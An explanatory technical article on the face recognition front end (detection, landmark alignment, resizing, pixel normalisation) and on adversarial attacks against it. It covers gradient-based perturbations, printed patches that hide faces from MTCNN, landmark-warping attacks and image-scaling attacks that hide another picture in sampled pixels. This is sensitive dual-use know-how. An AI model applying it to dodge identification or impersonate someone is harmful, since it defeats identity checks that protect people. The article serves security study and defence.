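# Image preprocessing and adversarial attacks in face recognition: alignment, resizing, normalisation and noise removal

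## From photograph to match decision, and where an attacker can interfere

Face recognition software decides whether two images show the same person, or identifies the person in a single image. It unlocks phones, approves payments and checks travellers at automated border gates. Almost every current system uses a neural network, the recogniser, to turn a picture of a face into a list of numbers called an embedding. Two pictures of the same person should produce similar embeddings.

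Before a photograph reaches the recogniser, other software finds the face, moves it into a standard position, shrinks it to a fixed size and rescales its pixel values. Some systems also remove noise. These steps, together called the front end, are meant to make the recogniser's input consistent. A photograph altered to mislead the recogniser, sometimes with a change too faint for a person to notice, passes through them too. Whether the front end hinders such attacks matters to engineers and also to people who alter their own portraits in the hope that a stranger's software will fail to match them.

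### One photograph, stage by stage

The portraits in CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity faces often used in this research, are colour photographs of 1024 by 1024 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255. A face detector returns a rectangle around the face, and the same model or a second one locates five landmarks: the eyes, the nose tip and the corners of the mouth. The front end then rotates, scales and shifts the picture until those landmarks lie as close as possible to five fixed positions, and cuts out a square of 112 by 112 pixels, called the aligned crop. If that square covered 560 by 560 pixels of the original, each pixel of the crop represents a block of five by five original pixels.

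The next step is pixel normalisation, which commonly subtracts 127.5 from each value and divides the result by 127.5. This gives a range of -1 to 1, with a value of 200 becoming about 0.57. The recogniser then turns the normalised image into an embedding. *ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2018) describes a recogniser that many later studies attack or defend. It takes 112 by 112 crops made from five facial points and produces an embedding of 512 numbers. The length is a design choice, and the older recogniser FaceNet produces 128 numbers, according to *An Evaluation of Forensic Facial Recognition* (2023).

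| Stage | What comes out | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph | Colour image, values 0 to 255 | 1024 × 1024 × 3 = 3,145,728 numbers |
| Face detection | Rectangle around the face | 4 numbers |
| Landmark location | Five points | 10 numbers |
| Alignment and resizing | Aligned crop | 112 × 112 × 3 = 37,632 numbers |
| Pixel normalisation | The same crop, values -1 to 1 | 37,632 numbers |
| Recogniser | Embedding | 512 numbers |
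| Comparison | Cosine similarity | 1 number |
| Threshold | Match or no match | Yes or no |

Real systems combine some of these operations or use different tools for them. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, Croft, Du and colleagues (2025) point out that each step has several versions, and that the choice of version can noticeably change the features the recogniser extracts.

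### From similarity to a decision

Cosine similarity measures how closely two embeddings *a* and *b* point the same way:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + … + *a*₅₁₂*b*₅₁₂) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

Here ‖*a*‖ is the length of *a*, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For example, with embeddings of only three numbers, if the stored embedding is (2, 1, 2) and the new one is (1, 2, 2), both have length 3. The numerator is 2 + 2 + 4 = 8, so the similarity is 8/9, or 0.89. A stranger's embedding of (1, 2, -2) gives a numerator of 2 + 2 - 4 = 0, so the similarity is 0. Doubling every number in an embedding doesn't change the similarity, which depends only on direction. In ArcFace, Deng and colleagues scale all embeddings to the same length during training, so only the angle between them can separate two people.

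A system needs a threshold to turn the score into a decision, and the right value differs between recognisers. *RobFR* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of attacks on face recognition, computes the best threshold for each of 15 recognisers on a standard set of test pairs. It uses the squared distance between unit-length embeddings, which equals 2 - 2cos, so its ArcFace threshold of 1.432 corresponds to a cosine of 0.284, an angle of about 73 degrees. The other thresholds convert to cosines between 0.16 and 0.46. A cosine of 0.3 is a match under the ArcFace threshold but a clear rejection under the FaceNet threshold of 0.42.

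An operator that needs security usually chooses the threshold from the false-accept rate it can tolerate. It collects many pairs of images of different people, scores them all, and sets the threshold so that only the permitted share scores above it. With a million such pairs and a target rate of 1 in 10,000, 100 pairs should score above the threshold. The demographic part of NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) used this method with mugshots and a stricter rate of 3 in 100,000. Raising the threshold also makes the system reject more genuine users.

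That procedure fits verification, a one-to-one comparison to decide whether two images show the same person. Identification compares one image with everybody on file, so each extra person adds another chance of a false match. If the comparisons were independent, a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 per comparison would give a 63% chance of at least one false match in a file of 10,000 people. The identification part of NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) therefore treats false positives as a function of both the threshold and the number of people enrolled.

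In its *Digital Identity Guidelines* of July 2025, the US standards agency NIST requires a false-accept rate of 1 in 10,000 or better for logging in by face or other biometrics. It also recommends that the system wrongly reject fewer than 5% of genuine attempts. The required false-accept rate applies to "zero-effort" impostors, who present their own face without trying to look like the account holder. It therefore does not measure how often a deliberately altered image gets through.

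Attack studies often use far looser thresholds. *DiffAttack* (2026) sets each recogniser's threshold at a false-accept rate of 0.01, and Croft and colleagues use 0.05, which are 100 and 500 times NIST's limit. A loose threshold makes it easier to pass as somebody else and harder to avoid being matched to oneself, so a success rate means little unless the threshold is also given. In the tests of *Adv-TGD* (2026), an attack that generates altered faces, unaltered source photographs passed as the target in 0.8% to 13.6% of cases, depending on the recogniser and the image collection.

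### What the attacker changes, and where

A perturbation is the change an attacker adds to an image to alter the recogniser's output. Its budget, written ε, is the largest change allowed to any single pixel value. A budget of 8/255 lets each value move up or down by at most 8 of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. The limit applies to each value separately, so an attacker can change every value by the full amount.

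An attacker alters a photograph either to stop it matching other pictures of the same person (dodging) or to make it match a chosen other person (impersonation). Croft and colleagues ran a dodging attack called LowKey on 3,000 CelebA-HQ photographs, with ArcFace as the recogniser. When the attack and the system cropped the face identically, a photograph scored -0.58 on average against its altered copy, compared with 1 against itself.

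The attacker's knowledge matters as much as the goal. A white-box attacker knows the recogniser, including its internal weights, and the front end. A black-box attacker does not, and usually builds the perturbation on a substitute model, hoping it will transfer, meaning that it will also fool the real one. *Adv-TGD*, for instance, optimises its images against three recognisers and then tests them on a fourth. An attacker may also know the recogniser but not the front end. Croft and colleagues studied an attacker who has the exact recogniser but the wrong front end.

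Vakhshiteh, Nickabadi and Ramachandra (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition*, distinguish physical attacks, which change the face before the camera captures it, from digital attacks, which change the captured image. Physical attacks have to survive lighting, movement and the camera itself, and *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) notes that they often need fabrication, equipment or separate optimisation for each identity. A perturbation of a few pixel steps is in practice a digital attack, because the attacker must control the image data, for example by uploading a portrait or substituting a video feed for the camera's. NIST treats the two routes separately. It requires face systems to test for fake faces held up to the camera, and recommends that operators check the integrity of the sensor.

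Laboratory studies often add the perturbation directly to the aligned crop, a third point of entry that few real attackers have. Yang and colleagues, for example, detected, aligned and resized the faces before attacking them, so those steps could not disturb the perturbation. Such results show the recogniser's weakness and are close to a worst case for the system around it.

### How gradient-based attacks find a perturbation

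A recogniser is a smooth calculation, so an attacker who has a copy of it can compute its gradient, which shows whether slightly increasing each of the 37,632 values in the crop would raise or lower the similarity, and how strongly. Engineers use the same calculation to adjust a network's weights during training, whereas the attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) uses this information once. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced it for image classifiers. For dodging, its face version is

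*x*′ = *x* + ε · sign(∇*D*)

where *x* is the image and *D* the distance between its embedding and that of a reference picture of the same person. Each pixel value moves by the full budget in whichever direction increases the distance. For impersonation, the reference shows the target and the sign flips. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that the method aims at speed and does not look for the smallest change that would work.

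Goodfellow and colleagues use a weighted sum to explain why such small changes matter. If a sum has *n* inputs with weights of average size *m*, changing every input by ε in the direction that increases the sum raises the total by ε*mn*. The effect therefore grows with the number of pixels, even if the limit on each pixel's change stays the same. Random noise of the same strength mostly cancels out. With equal-sized weights, it typically changes the total by ε*m*√*n*, so for a crop of 37,632 values the coordinated change has about 194 times the effect. A real network is not a single weighted sum, but the paper's experiments on handwritten digits are consistent with this explanation. Training on FGSM images cut a network's error rate on such images from 89.4% to 17.9%, whereas training with random noise of the same size left it between 86% and 90%. A preprocessing step that handles ordinary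 camera noise well may therefore do little against an adversarial perturbation.

FGSM computes the gradient once and takes a single step, although the gradient changes as the image does. Iterative attacks take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each. Projected gradient descent (PGD), from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), starts from a random point within the perturbation budget and clips any value that falls outside it. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) explains that clipping is necessary because, with a random start and a freely chosen step size, the image could otherwise leave these bounds.

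Small steps fit the perturbation closely to one model, so it transfers less well to others. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) proposed MI-FGSM to address this in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*. It keeps a running total of past gradients and follows the sign of the total, so a direction that helps only briefly is outweighed. Against a classifier of everyday objects that the attacker knew fully, FGSM succeeded on 72.3% of images, while the plain iterative method and MI-FGSM succeeded on all of them. The same adversarial images fooled a related classifier 28.2% of the time with FGSM, 22.8% with the plain iterative method and 48.8% with MI-FGSM.

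Face recognisers are just as fragile. For ArcFace, Yang and colleagues measured the smallest budget an attacker needed in the white-box setting. With an iterative attack that performs much like PGD, the median was 1.53 pixel steps for dodging and 1.20 for impersonation. High accuracy on ordinary photographs did not protect against these attacks. *StyleAT* (2026) reports the same for seven recognisers with accuracy above 99%, using attacks that change the look of the face instead of adding noise.

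In *RobFR*, Yang and colleagues call impersonation the harder goal, yet under this attack it needed the smaller change for 14 of their 15 recognisers. The thresholds probably explain this. Under ArcFace, the similarity between photos of two strangers starts near 0 and has to rise only to 0.284 for a match, while the similarity between two photos of one person, at say 0.7, has to fall much further to prevent one. A stricter threshold could well reverse the order.

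### Standardising, purifying and detecting

People use "preprocessing" for three jobs that need different evidence. Standardising, which includes alignment, resizing and pixel normalisation, gives the recogniser the kind of input it was trained on, and should be measured by accuracy on ordinary photographs. Purification transforms an image to remove a possible perturbation, and succeeds if the embedding moves back towards that of the unaltered photograph without harming everybody else's embeddings. An adversarial detector leaves the image unchanged and classifies it as tampered with or clean, and should be measured by how well its score separates the two.

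Definitions of "purification" vary. Kilany and Mahfouz (2025), in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks*, use the term only for cleaning images already flagged as adversarial, which spares genuine users some false rejections. The broader sense, which covers cleaning any image, is more practical because a filter works the same way whether or not the image has been flagged.

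One operation can affect all three jobs, and good results on one don't show how well it does the others. For example, shrinking a photograph standardises its size, may blur away part of a perturbation, and may erase the traces that an adversarial detector relies on.

How well any preprocessing step protects against attack can depend on whether the attacker planned for it. A step that weakens a perturbation made without it in mind may not weaken one made with it in mind, because an attacker who knows about the step can include it in the gradient calculation. LowKey already does this with face detection, alignment and resizing.

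## Face detection and alignment

Detection, cropping and alignment are separate operations, although much software performs all three in one call. A face detector returns a rectangle called a bounding box. Cropping only extracts the pixels inside the box, whereas alignment also moves the facial landmarks to standard positions.

A bounding-box crop keeps the face's rotation and scale from the photograph. The box is upright, so a tilted head stays tilted. Resizing every box to 112 by 112 pixels makes the faces similar in size, but detectors differ in how tightly they draw the box. If one detector's box is 15% wider than another's, the eyes end up 13% closer together in the resized crop.

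After alignment, the landmarks determine the crop, so the edges of the box no longer matter. Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026) report in *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* that aligning on five landmarks removes most of the variation between detectors. They name MTCNN and RetinaFace as the standard detectors for this purpose.

### MTCNN and RetinaFace

MTCNN, published in 2016, runs three small neural networks one after another. Because faces vary in size, the software first makes a series of smaller and smaller copies of the photograph. *Real-world adversarial attack on MTCNN face detection system* (Kaziakhmedov, Kireev and colleagues, 2019) gives the commonly used settings. Each copy is 0.709 times as wide as the one before, with about half the area, and the series stops at 21 pixels. A portrait 1024 pixels wide yields 12 images, including the original.

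The first network, P-Net, scans each of these images with a 12-by-12-pixel window and proposes regions that might contain a face. The software discards proposals that overlap too much. The second network, R-Net, refines the rest, and the third, O-Net, places the five landmarks. Each network drops candidates that score below its threshold, so a face that P-Net misses never reaches the other two.

RetinaFace (2019) finds boxes and landmarks with a single network. Kaziakhmedov and colleagues note that single-network detectors do better on benchmarks, while cascades such as MTCNN are usually faster at comparable quality. RetinaFace has also influenced recognisers through their training data. Kim, Su and colleagues (2024) report in *KeyPoint Relative Position Encoding for Face Recognition* that three widely used training collections contain faces already aligned by RetinaFace. The ready-made model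 packs of *InsightFace*, an open-source face analysis library, use a later detector, SCRFD.

Albiero (2021) points out in *img2pose* that developers tune a landmark finder to a particular face detector, so replacing the detector means retuning the landmark finder. *img2pose* estimates the head's position and orientation directly, partly because landmarks are hard to locate on tiny faces.

### Fitting five landmarks to the template

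The ArcFace template gives each landmark a fixed position in the 112 by 112 crop. The coordinates below are in pixels from the top left corner, and "left" and "right" refer to the sides of the picture.

| Landmark | Across | Down |
|---|---|---|
| Left eye | 38.29 | 51.70 |
| Right eye | 73.53 | 51.50 |
| Nose tip | 56.03 | 71.74 |
| Left mouth corner | 41.55 | 92.37 |
| Right mouth corner | 70.73 | 92.20 |

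The front end and the recogniser must use the same alignment template. The developer zhaoy's 2017 alignment code produces a crop only 96 pixels wide, with the same five points 8 pixels further left.

To bring a face into this position, the software uses a similarity transform, which combines one scale *s*, one rotation θ and a shift (*t*₁, *t*₂). It moves the point (*x*, *y*) in the photograph to (*u*, *v*) in the crop:

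*u* = *s*(*x* cos θ − *y* sin θ) + *t*₁

*v* = *s*(*x* sin θ + *y* cos θ) + *t*₂

There are four unknowns and ten template coordinates to match, so an exact match is rarely possible. The software instead picks the values that minimise the sum of the squared distances between the transformed landmarks and their template positions. The Umeyama estimator calculates this least-squares fit directly, without trial and error. In two dimensions the result is short. Let (*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ) be each landmark's position relative to the average of the five landmarks in the photograph, and (*u*ᵢ, *v*ᵢ) its template position relative to the template's average. Then

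*s* cos θ = Σ(*x*ᵢ*u*ᵢ + *y*ᵢ*v*ᵢ) / Σ(*x*ᵢ² + *y*ᵢ²)

*s* sin θ = Σ(*x*ᵢ*v*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ*u*ᵢ) / Σ(*x*ᵢ² + *y*ᵢ²)

and the shift places one average on top of the other. Since the same scale applies in both directions, the transform cannot stretch a face. A long face stays long, which is useful, because proportions help to identify people. For the same reason the transform cannot undo a sideways turn of the head.

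A fit to the two eyes alone shows how sensitive alignment is to landmark errors. Suppose the eyes are level and 140 pixels apart in the photograph. The template puts them about 35 pixels apart, so the scale is 35/140 = 0.25, the rotation is practically zero, and the crop covers a square of 448 pixels in the original. If the landmark finder places one eye 4 pixels too far out, the measured distance becomes 144 pixels and the scale 0.243, so the face comes out 2.8% too small. If it places the eye 4 pixels too low, the scale hardly changes, but the line between the eyes appears to slope by arctan(4/140), or 1.6 degrees, and the software wrongly rotates the whole face by that angle. In both cases, the true eye lands about one pixel from its proper place in the crop.

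The other three landmarks reduce the error. If they and the second eye fit the template exactly, the formulas above show that either mistake changes the scale by about 0.7% and adds a rotation of about 0.4 degrees.

Researchers usually express landmark errors as a percentage of a facial distance, often the distance between the eyes, so that large and small faces count equally. *Fast Facial Landmark Detection and Applications* (Khabarlak and Koriashkina, 2021) describes a common measure that counts an image as a failure if its landmarks are off by 10% or more on average. The misplaced eye in the example is off by 2.9%. On a smaller face, an error of fewer pixels gives the same percentage. If the eyes are 7 pixels apart, placing one eye one pixel too low tilts a two-eye fit by 8 degrees.

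### What alignment adds, and what mistakes cost

In 2017, Ferrari, Lisanti and colleagues cast doubt on the benefit of alignment in *Investigating Nuisance Factors in Face Recognition with DCNN Representation*. They trained the same network on several versions of 2.6 million photographs of 2,622 people and tested each version on IJB-A, a benchmark of difficult photographs and video frames. With tight boxes, running from the chin to just above the eyebrows, aligning both the training and the test images raised the share of people identified at the first guess from 75.0% to 81.7%. With boxes around the whole head, the unaligned version did slightly better, at 88.6% against 86.1%.

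Inconsistency between training and test images reduced accuracy far more. A network trained on tight, unaligned crops had an identification rate of only 58.2% on large, aligned ones. Ferrari and colleagues concluded that training and test images must match. They also concluded that networks gain nothing from normalising the image, but their own tight-box results count against this.

Many leading recognisers are now trained on aligned faces, so consistency between training and input images is a reason to align the input too. Kim and colleagues trained networks on aligned faces and tested them on the same benchmarks with either resized bounding-box crops or faces aligned by RetinaFace. The aligned faces gave better results every time.

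The alignment accuracy needed depends on the image and the threshold. Ferrari and colleagues cite a 2016 study of photographs taken under controlled conditions, in which recognition tolerated landmark errors of up to 10% of the distance between the eyes, or 14 pixels in the example above. Saadabadi, Malakshan and colleagues (2024), in *ARoFace*, found much less tolerance with harder images. They added small random changes of scale, rotation and position to the aligned faces of two benchmarks, IJB-B and IJB-C, which mix good photographs with poor ones. The table gives the share of genuine comparisons that two recognisers still accepted at a false-accept rate of 1 in 100,000. AdaFace is a recogniser whose training takes image quality into account.

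| Recogniser and benchmark | Aligned | Misaligned | Misaligned, after ARoFace training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace, IJB-B | 92.1% | 45.7% | 61.1% |
| ArcFace, IJB-C | 95.3% | 16.2% | 28.9% |
| AdaFace, IJB-B | 90.9% | 15.7% | 48.6% |
| AdaFace, IJB-C | 95.3% | 2.2% | 20.2% |

At a false-accept rate of 1 in 100, the same misalignment lowered ArcFace's accuracy on IJB-B by only 5.5 percentage points, from 97.8% to 92.3%, because a looser threshold leaves more room for a similarity score to drop. Saadabadi and colleagues report that recognisers withstand small alignment errors in sharp faces but fail on poor-quality ones. Landmark finders also make mistakes on poor images, so the two problems tend to occur together. The experiment misaligned the test faces deliberately, so the table shows the effect of misalignment when it happens, not how much accuracy a working system loses to it overall.

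The last column comes from a change in training. For every training face, ARoFace searches for the rotation, scale and shift that most increase the recogniser's error, within a limit on how far the landmarks may move. The search takes one step along the sign of the gradient, much as FGSM does, but adjusts four numbers instead of tens of thousands of pixel values. The recogniser then learns from both the original and the misaligned face.

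This raised ArcFace's first-guess identification accuracy from 63.8% to 67.5% on TinyFace, whose images average 20 by 16 pixels, and left accuracy on well-aligned faces about the same. Random misalignment during training also helped on TinyFace, but it sharply lowered accuracy on IJB-B and IJB-C. Even with the better method, ArcFace rejects most genuine comparisons on misaligned IJB-C faces, so it still needs accurate landmarks.

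*DArFace* (Gulshad and Aldahlawi, 2025) adds local distortions during training, such as a slightly warped eye or lip, and reports further gains on TinyFace, IJB-B and IJB-C.

Kim and colleagues instead supply the landmarks to the recogniser. Their network divides the image into patches and learns how much weight to give each patch when processing another. Their method makes these weights depend on where the patches lie relative to the eyes, nose and mouth, so the network can still relate each patch to the facial features when the crop is badly aligned. *Person Recognition at Altitude and Range* (2025) uses this method to recognise people from far away. The method still depends on landmarks, so an incorrect landmark can cause recognition errors.

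*SapiensID* (2025) drops alignment and proposes a recogniser that accepts any image of a person, with or without a visible face. This would remove one source of failure but make the recogniser's task harder.

### Hiding a face from the detector

Every step after detection depends on the bounding box, so an attacker can ignore the recogniser and try to stop the detector from finding a face. In a white-box attack, Kaziakhmedov and colleagues did this to MTCNN with grey patterns printed on an ordinary black-and-white printer and attached to a medical mask or directly to the cheeks.

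The researchers targeted P-Net, the first network in MTCNN's cascade. MTCNN had a reputation for robustness, partly because a cascade is hard to attack as a whole with gradient methods, but an attacker needs to defeat only the first network. The researchers optimised the patterns to lower P-Net's face score on many pictures at once, with different head positions and lighting, so that the effect would persist despite movement in front of a real camera. They also favoured patterns without sharp jumps in brightness.

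In videos recorded at close, medium and longer range, MTCNN missed the face much more often when the wearer had the patches on, both with and without the mask. However, the patterns did not work well on people whose pictures had not been used in the optimisation. Success was also measured as the share of missed frames, whereas a surveillance camera records many frames of each passer-by and may need only one good one. If a patch hid the face in 90% of frames, and the frames were independent, the chance of staying hidden through 30 of them would be about 4%. Successive frames are not independent, so the real chance would be higher, but a high miss rate per frame is still far from a guarantee that the camera never detects the face.

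Later detectors lack the weakness that this attack used. RetinaFace has no small first network that can end the search, so a pattern made for P-Net has no obvious reason to work on it. But its design does not make it safe from a new attack. A single network is, if anything, easier to attack with gradients than a cascade, because the attacker can follow the calculation from the output back to the image.

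Five years after the MTCNN study, *Enhancing Remote Adversarial Patch Attacks on Face Detectors with Tiling and Scaling* (2024) presented an attack that places patches away from the face. Such remote attacks are harder against face detectors than against general object detectors. Face detectors have to find small and distant faces, so only a small area around each face influences the result, which leaves few places where a remote patch can work. Repeating the patch and adjusting its size to the face still obstructed detection, and was more effective than using patches made for a general object detector. The evidence suggests that attackers need a new method for a newer detector, not that the detector resists attack as such.

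### What happens when no face is found

If the detector finds no face, there is no crop, no embedding and no comparison. Whether this helps the attacker depends on what the system does by default.

A watchlist system compares passers-by with a list of wanted people and raises an alarm when one matches. If the detector misses a face, the system does nothing, and the operator gets no sign that it missed someone. A door controlled by face recognition opens only for a match, so it normally stays shut for someone whose face the detector misses, as it does for a stranger. Hiding from the detector is therefore a form of dodging and has no direct use for impersonation.

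The same reasoning applies to people who want to keep their portraits out of a face search engine. Parlayıcı and colleagues count a photograph as protected if the detector finds no face in it, since the system then has nothing to match.

There are exceptions in both cases. A door with a fallback, such as a PIN or an inattentive guard, may be easier to pass once the face check has failed, so an attacker may want it to fail. A watchlist operator can add a body detector and have staff look at anyone without a visible face, but scarves, hats and people looking at their phones cause many false alarms. A system can also combine the face with body shape and gait, as *Person Recognition at Altitude and Range* does.

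### Moving the landmarks

*Fast Geometrically-Perturbed Adversarial Faces* (Dabouei, Soleymani and colleagues, 2018) describes a different attack, which changes a face's geometry but leaves the face easy to detect. The attack locates 68 landmarks on a portrait, calculates which small movements of them would most disrupt recognition, and smoothly warps the photograph to move them there. The technique is called landmark manipulation, but it targets the recogniser, not the landmark detector. The resulting image has no noise pattern and looks like an ordinary photograph of a slightly different face.

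In a white-box test, a FaceNet recogniser had to name one of about 10,000 known people, and the attack succeeded if the recogniser chose the wrong person. The basic version succeeded on 99.86% of the images. A second version, which moves all the landmarks of an eye, the nose or the mouth together to keep the face natural, succeeded on 99.96%. Both versions took about a quarter of a second or less per image. In the basic version, moving the nose alone was enough in 82.5% of cases and moving the jaw alone in 12.5%. A wrong name does not imply that the similarity between two photographs of the same person would fall below a verification threshold.

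Alignment cannot reverse such a warp. It applies one scale, one rotation and one shift to the whole image, so it can undo a movement of the whole face but not a movement of the nose relative to the eyes. However, the altered images went straight into the recogniser, so the success rates do not include the effect of repeating detection, alignment and resizing, which can weaken an attack.

Training recognisers on noise-like adversarial images gave only partial protection. FGSM succeeded on 16% to 19% of images against three recognisers trained this way, while the two landmark attacks succeeded on 54% to 67%. This fits how the attacks work, since the recognisers had learned to ignore small changes in brightness but not changes in the shape of the face.

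Dabouei and colleagues were thinking of attacks on enrolment photographs, which people submit when a system first registers them. These attacks are harder than attacks on a live camera because the operator has plenty of time to examine the picture. But if one succeeds, the system keeps the altered picture as its reference, and the person may escape recognition for years.

An attacker could also target the landmark detector so that the front end misaligns the face. In the ARoFace measurements, a small misalignment made many genuine comparisons fail when the images were poor and the threshold was strict, so this attack could work for dodging. It would be much less useful for impersonation, because tilting or shrinking a face does not make it look like a specific other person.

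## Resizing and image-scaling attacks

Alignment usually shrinks the face, so the software must compute each pixel of the crop from the pixels of the photograph. Some common methods use only a few of the photograph's pixels, and an attacker who knows the method can hide a second picture in them.

### Which source pixels count

Resizing computes each new pixel as a weighted sum of old ones. Along a single row, output pixel *p* has the value

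*d*ₚ = Σ *w*(*u* − *g*ₚ) *s*ᵤ

where *s*ᵤ is source pixel *u* and *g*ₚ is the position in the source row that corresponds to output pixel *p*. These positions form the resampling grid. The function *w*, called the kernel, gives each source pixel a weight that depends on its distance from *g*ₚ. Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, describe all the common methods in this way, using two numbers. The scaling ratio β is the source width divided by the output width, which is also the distance between neighbouring grid positions. The kernel width σ is the number of pixels in a row that the kernel spans.

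The common methods differ mainly in their kernels:

- Nearest-neighbour interpolation copies the one source pixel closest to each grid position.
- Bilinear interpolation takes the two closest pixels in each direction, four in all, and gives the closer ones more weight.
- Bicubic interpolation takes four in each direction, sixteen in all, weighted along a cubic curve.
- Area interpolation averages every pixel in the block that the output pixel covers.

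Shrinking a 1024-pixel portrait to 112 pixels gives a scaling factor β of 9.14. Under the bilinear formula in Lohn's *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020), the first grid position lies 4.57 pixels from the left edge, between the centres of the fifth and sixth source pixels. The fifth gets 93% of the weight and the sixth 7%. The next position lies at 13.71, between the centres of the fourteenth and fifteenth pixels, so pixels 7 to 13 have no influence. The same weights apply vertically, so one source pixel supplies 86% of the top-left output pixel.

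Skipping pixels also distorts images that haven't been tampered with. Suppose a shirt has fine stripes that repeat every 9 pixels, while the grid takes a sample every 9.14. Each sample lands slightly further along the stripe cycle than the last, so the small image shows broad stripes, repeating every 63 of its own pixels, that aren't on the shirt. This effect is called aliasing. A grid can represent only patterns that repeat over at least two of its steps, here about 18 source pixels, and anything finer can turn into a false coarse pattern.

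Anti-aliasing removes the finer patterns before they can do this, usually by widening the kernel as the ratio grows. Area interpolation does so automatically, because its blocks grow with the ratio. Anti-aliasing also blurs the image slightly.

### What shrinking a face costs

Face recognisers lose very little accuracy by working at 112 pixels. In *Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression*, Hurtik and Sochor (2026) cropped the same faces at five sizes from photographs taken in uncontrolled conditions. They compared each crop's embedding with the one from the 112-pixel crop and measured the equal-error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where false accepts and false rejections are equally common.

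| Recogniser | Similarity to 112-pixel embedding, at 64 pixels | Same, at 224 pixels | Equal-error rate at 64 pixels | At 112 pixels | At 224 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 0.938 | 0.994 | 0.39% | 0.21% | 0.20% |
| TopoFR | 0.947 | 0.994 | 0.30% | 0.17% | 0.16% |
| EdgeFace-XS | 0.968 | 0.997 | 1.86% | 1.40% | 1.34% |
| LVFace-L | 0.710 | 0.899 | 0.45% | 0.30% | 0.28% |

Reducing the image size from 224 to 112 pixels added at most 0.06 percentage points of error, but reducing it further to 64 nearly doubled ArcFace's error rate. Unlike the other models, LVFace-L produces an embedding that shifts considerably when the resolution changes in either direction, yet its accuracy is about the same at 224 pixels as at 112. An embedding can therefore shift without losing identity information, as long as the system prepares both photographs at the same size.

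ArcFace takes a 112-pixel input, so a 224-pixel crop has to be shrunk again before use. The table therefore cannot show how much a recogniser designed for larger images would gain. Hurtik and Sochor also report that the 64-pixel crops kept 99.9% of the energy in the image's light and dark patterns, yet the error rates rose. The energy figure is a poor guide to identity because broad areas of light and shade account for nearly all of it, and the fine detail that helps to tell people apart contributes little.

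### A picture that changes when it shrinks

An image-scaling attack exploits the fact that resizing can skip pixels. *Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2017) described the idea, and *Seeing is Not Believing* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2019) automated it. In one of its examples, a picture 672 pixels wide looks like a sheep. When the picture is reduced to 224 pixels wide, it looks like a white wolf, and an image classifier labels it as one.

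The attacker starts with a source image *S*, which people should see, and a small target image *T*, which the model should receive. The attack image has to meet two conditions. At full size it must look like *S*, and after resizing it must look like *T*. Xiao and colleagues express this as an optimisation problem for the perturbation Δ:

minimise ‖Δ‖²

subject to |scale(*S* + Δ) − *T*| ≤ τ for every output value, and 0 ≤ *S* + Δ ≤ 255 for every source value

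Here ‖Δ‖² is the sum of the squared changes and τ is a small tolerance, which Xiao and colleagues set to 1% of the pixel range, or about 2.5 intensity levels. The objective is quadratic, and the constraints are linear because resizing is a weighted sum. Standard solvers handle such problems well. Libraries usually resize in one direction and then the other. The attack works through these two stages in reverse, solving a small problem for each column and each row.

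An attack on nearest-neighbour interpolation does not require a solver. The output depends only on the source pixels that the resizing grid samples, so the attacker writes the target's values into those pixels and leaves the rest unchanged. Reducing a 1024 × 1024 image to 112 × 112 samples 12,544 of 1,048,576 source pixels, or 1.2%.

Area interpolation makes the same attack far more conspicuous. If the source and target differ by 60 brightness steps everywhere, an attack on nearest-neighbour interpolation changes about one pixel in 84 by 60 steps. With area interpolation, the average of each 84-pixel block has to move by 60 steps. The smallest squared change that does this moves every pixel by 60, which turns the source into the target. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a common measure of the damage, is higher when the attack image is closer to the source. It is 31.8 decibels for the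 first attack and 12.6 for the second. Quiring and colleagues treat anything above 25 as a strong match and anything below 15 as a failed attack.

An attacker can also change fewer pixels by larger amounts, but the maximum pixel value of 255 limits how few. If every pixel in a block has the value 100, each can rise by at most 155, so raising the block's average by 60 means turning 39% of the pixels white.

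Unlike the gradient methods described earlier, this attack makes large changes to a few pixels instead of small changes to all of them, so a budget of 8/255 would rule it out. The attacker also does not need to know anything about the recogniser, only the resizing method and the output size. If the target is an ordinary photograph of another person, the recogniser correctly identifies that person, so making it more robust would not help.

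An image-scaling attack on an enrolment photograph could make the system store somebody else's embedding, while an official who inspects the full-size file would see the applicant. This is an inference from how the attack works, because Xiao and colleagues worked with images of animals and everyday objects, not faces.

Keeping the resizing settings secret offers little protection. In a black-box test, Xiao and colleagues inferred the settings of four commercial image recognition services from the services' answers to test images. This was feasible because they had to consider only 600 combinations of size, library and method. They then hid the same image of a sheep in 935 photographs of other subjects and sent them to the services. Three of the four gave "sheep" or "goat" as their most confident answer for every picture.

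*Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* (2021) combines image-scaling and adversarial attacks by hiding an adversarial perturbation in the sampled pixels. Unlike a plain scaling attack, the combined attack depends on the model, but the attacker no longer has to hide a whole unrelated picture.

### Preventing the attack

Quiring and colleagues trace the weakness to the relation between ratio and kernel width. For a square image, the share of source pixels that resizing reads is at most

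*r* ≤ σ² / β²

If the kernel has a fixed width, the attacker can make this share as small as they like by supplying a larger image. The next table applies the formula to a reduction from 1024 to 112 pixels, using the kernel widths that Quiring and colleagues found in the source code of OpenCV 4.1, TensorFlow 1.14 and Pillow 6.0.

| Method | Kernel width in OpenCV and TensorFlow | Share of pixels read | Kernel width in Pillow | Share of pixels read |
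|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | 1 | 1.2% | 1 | 1.2% |
| Bilinear | 2 | 4.8% | 2β | All |
| Bicubic | 4 | 19% | 4β | All |
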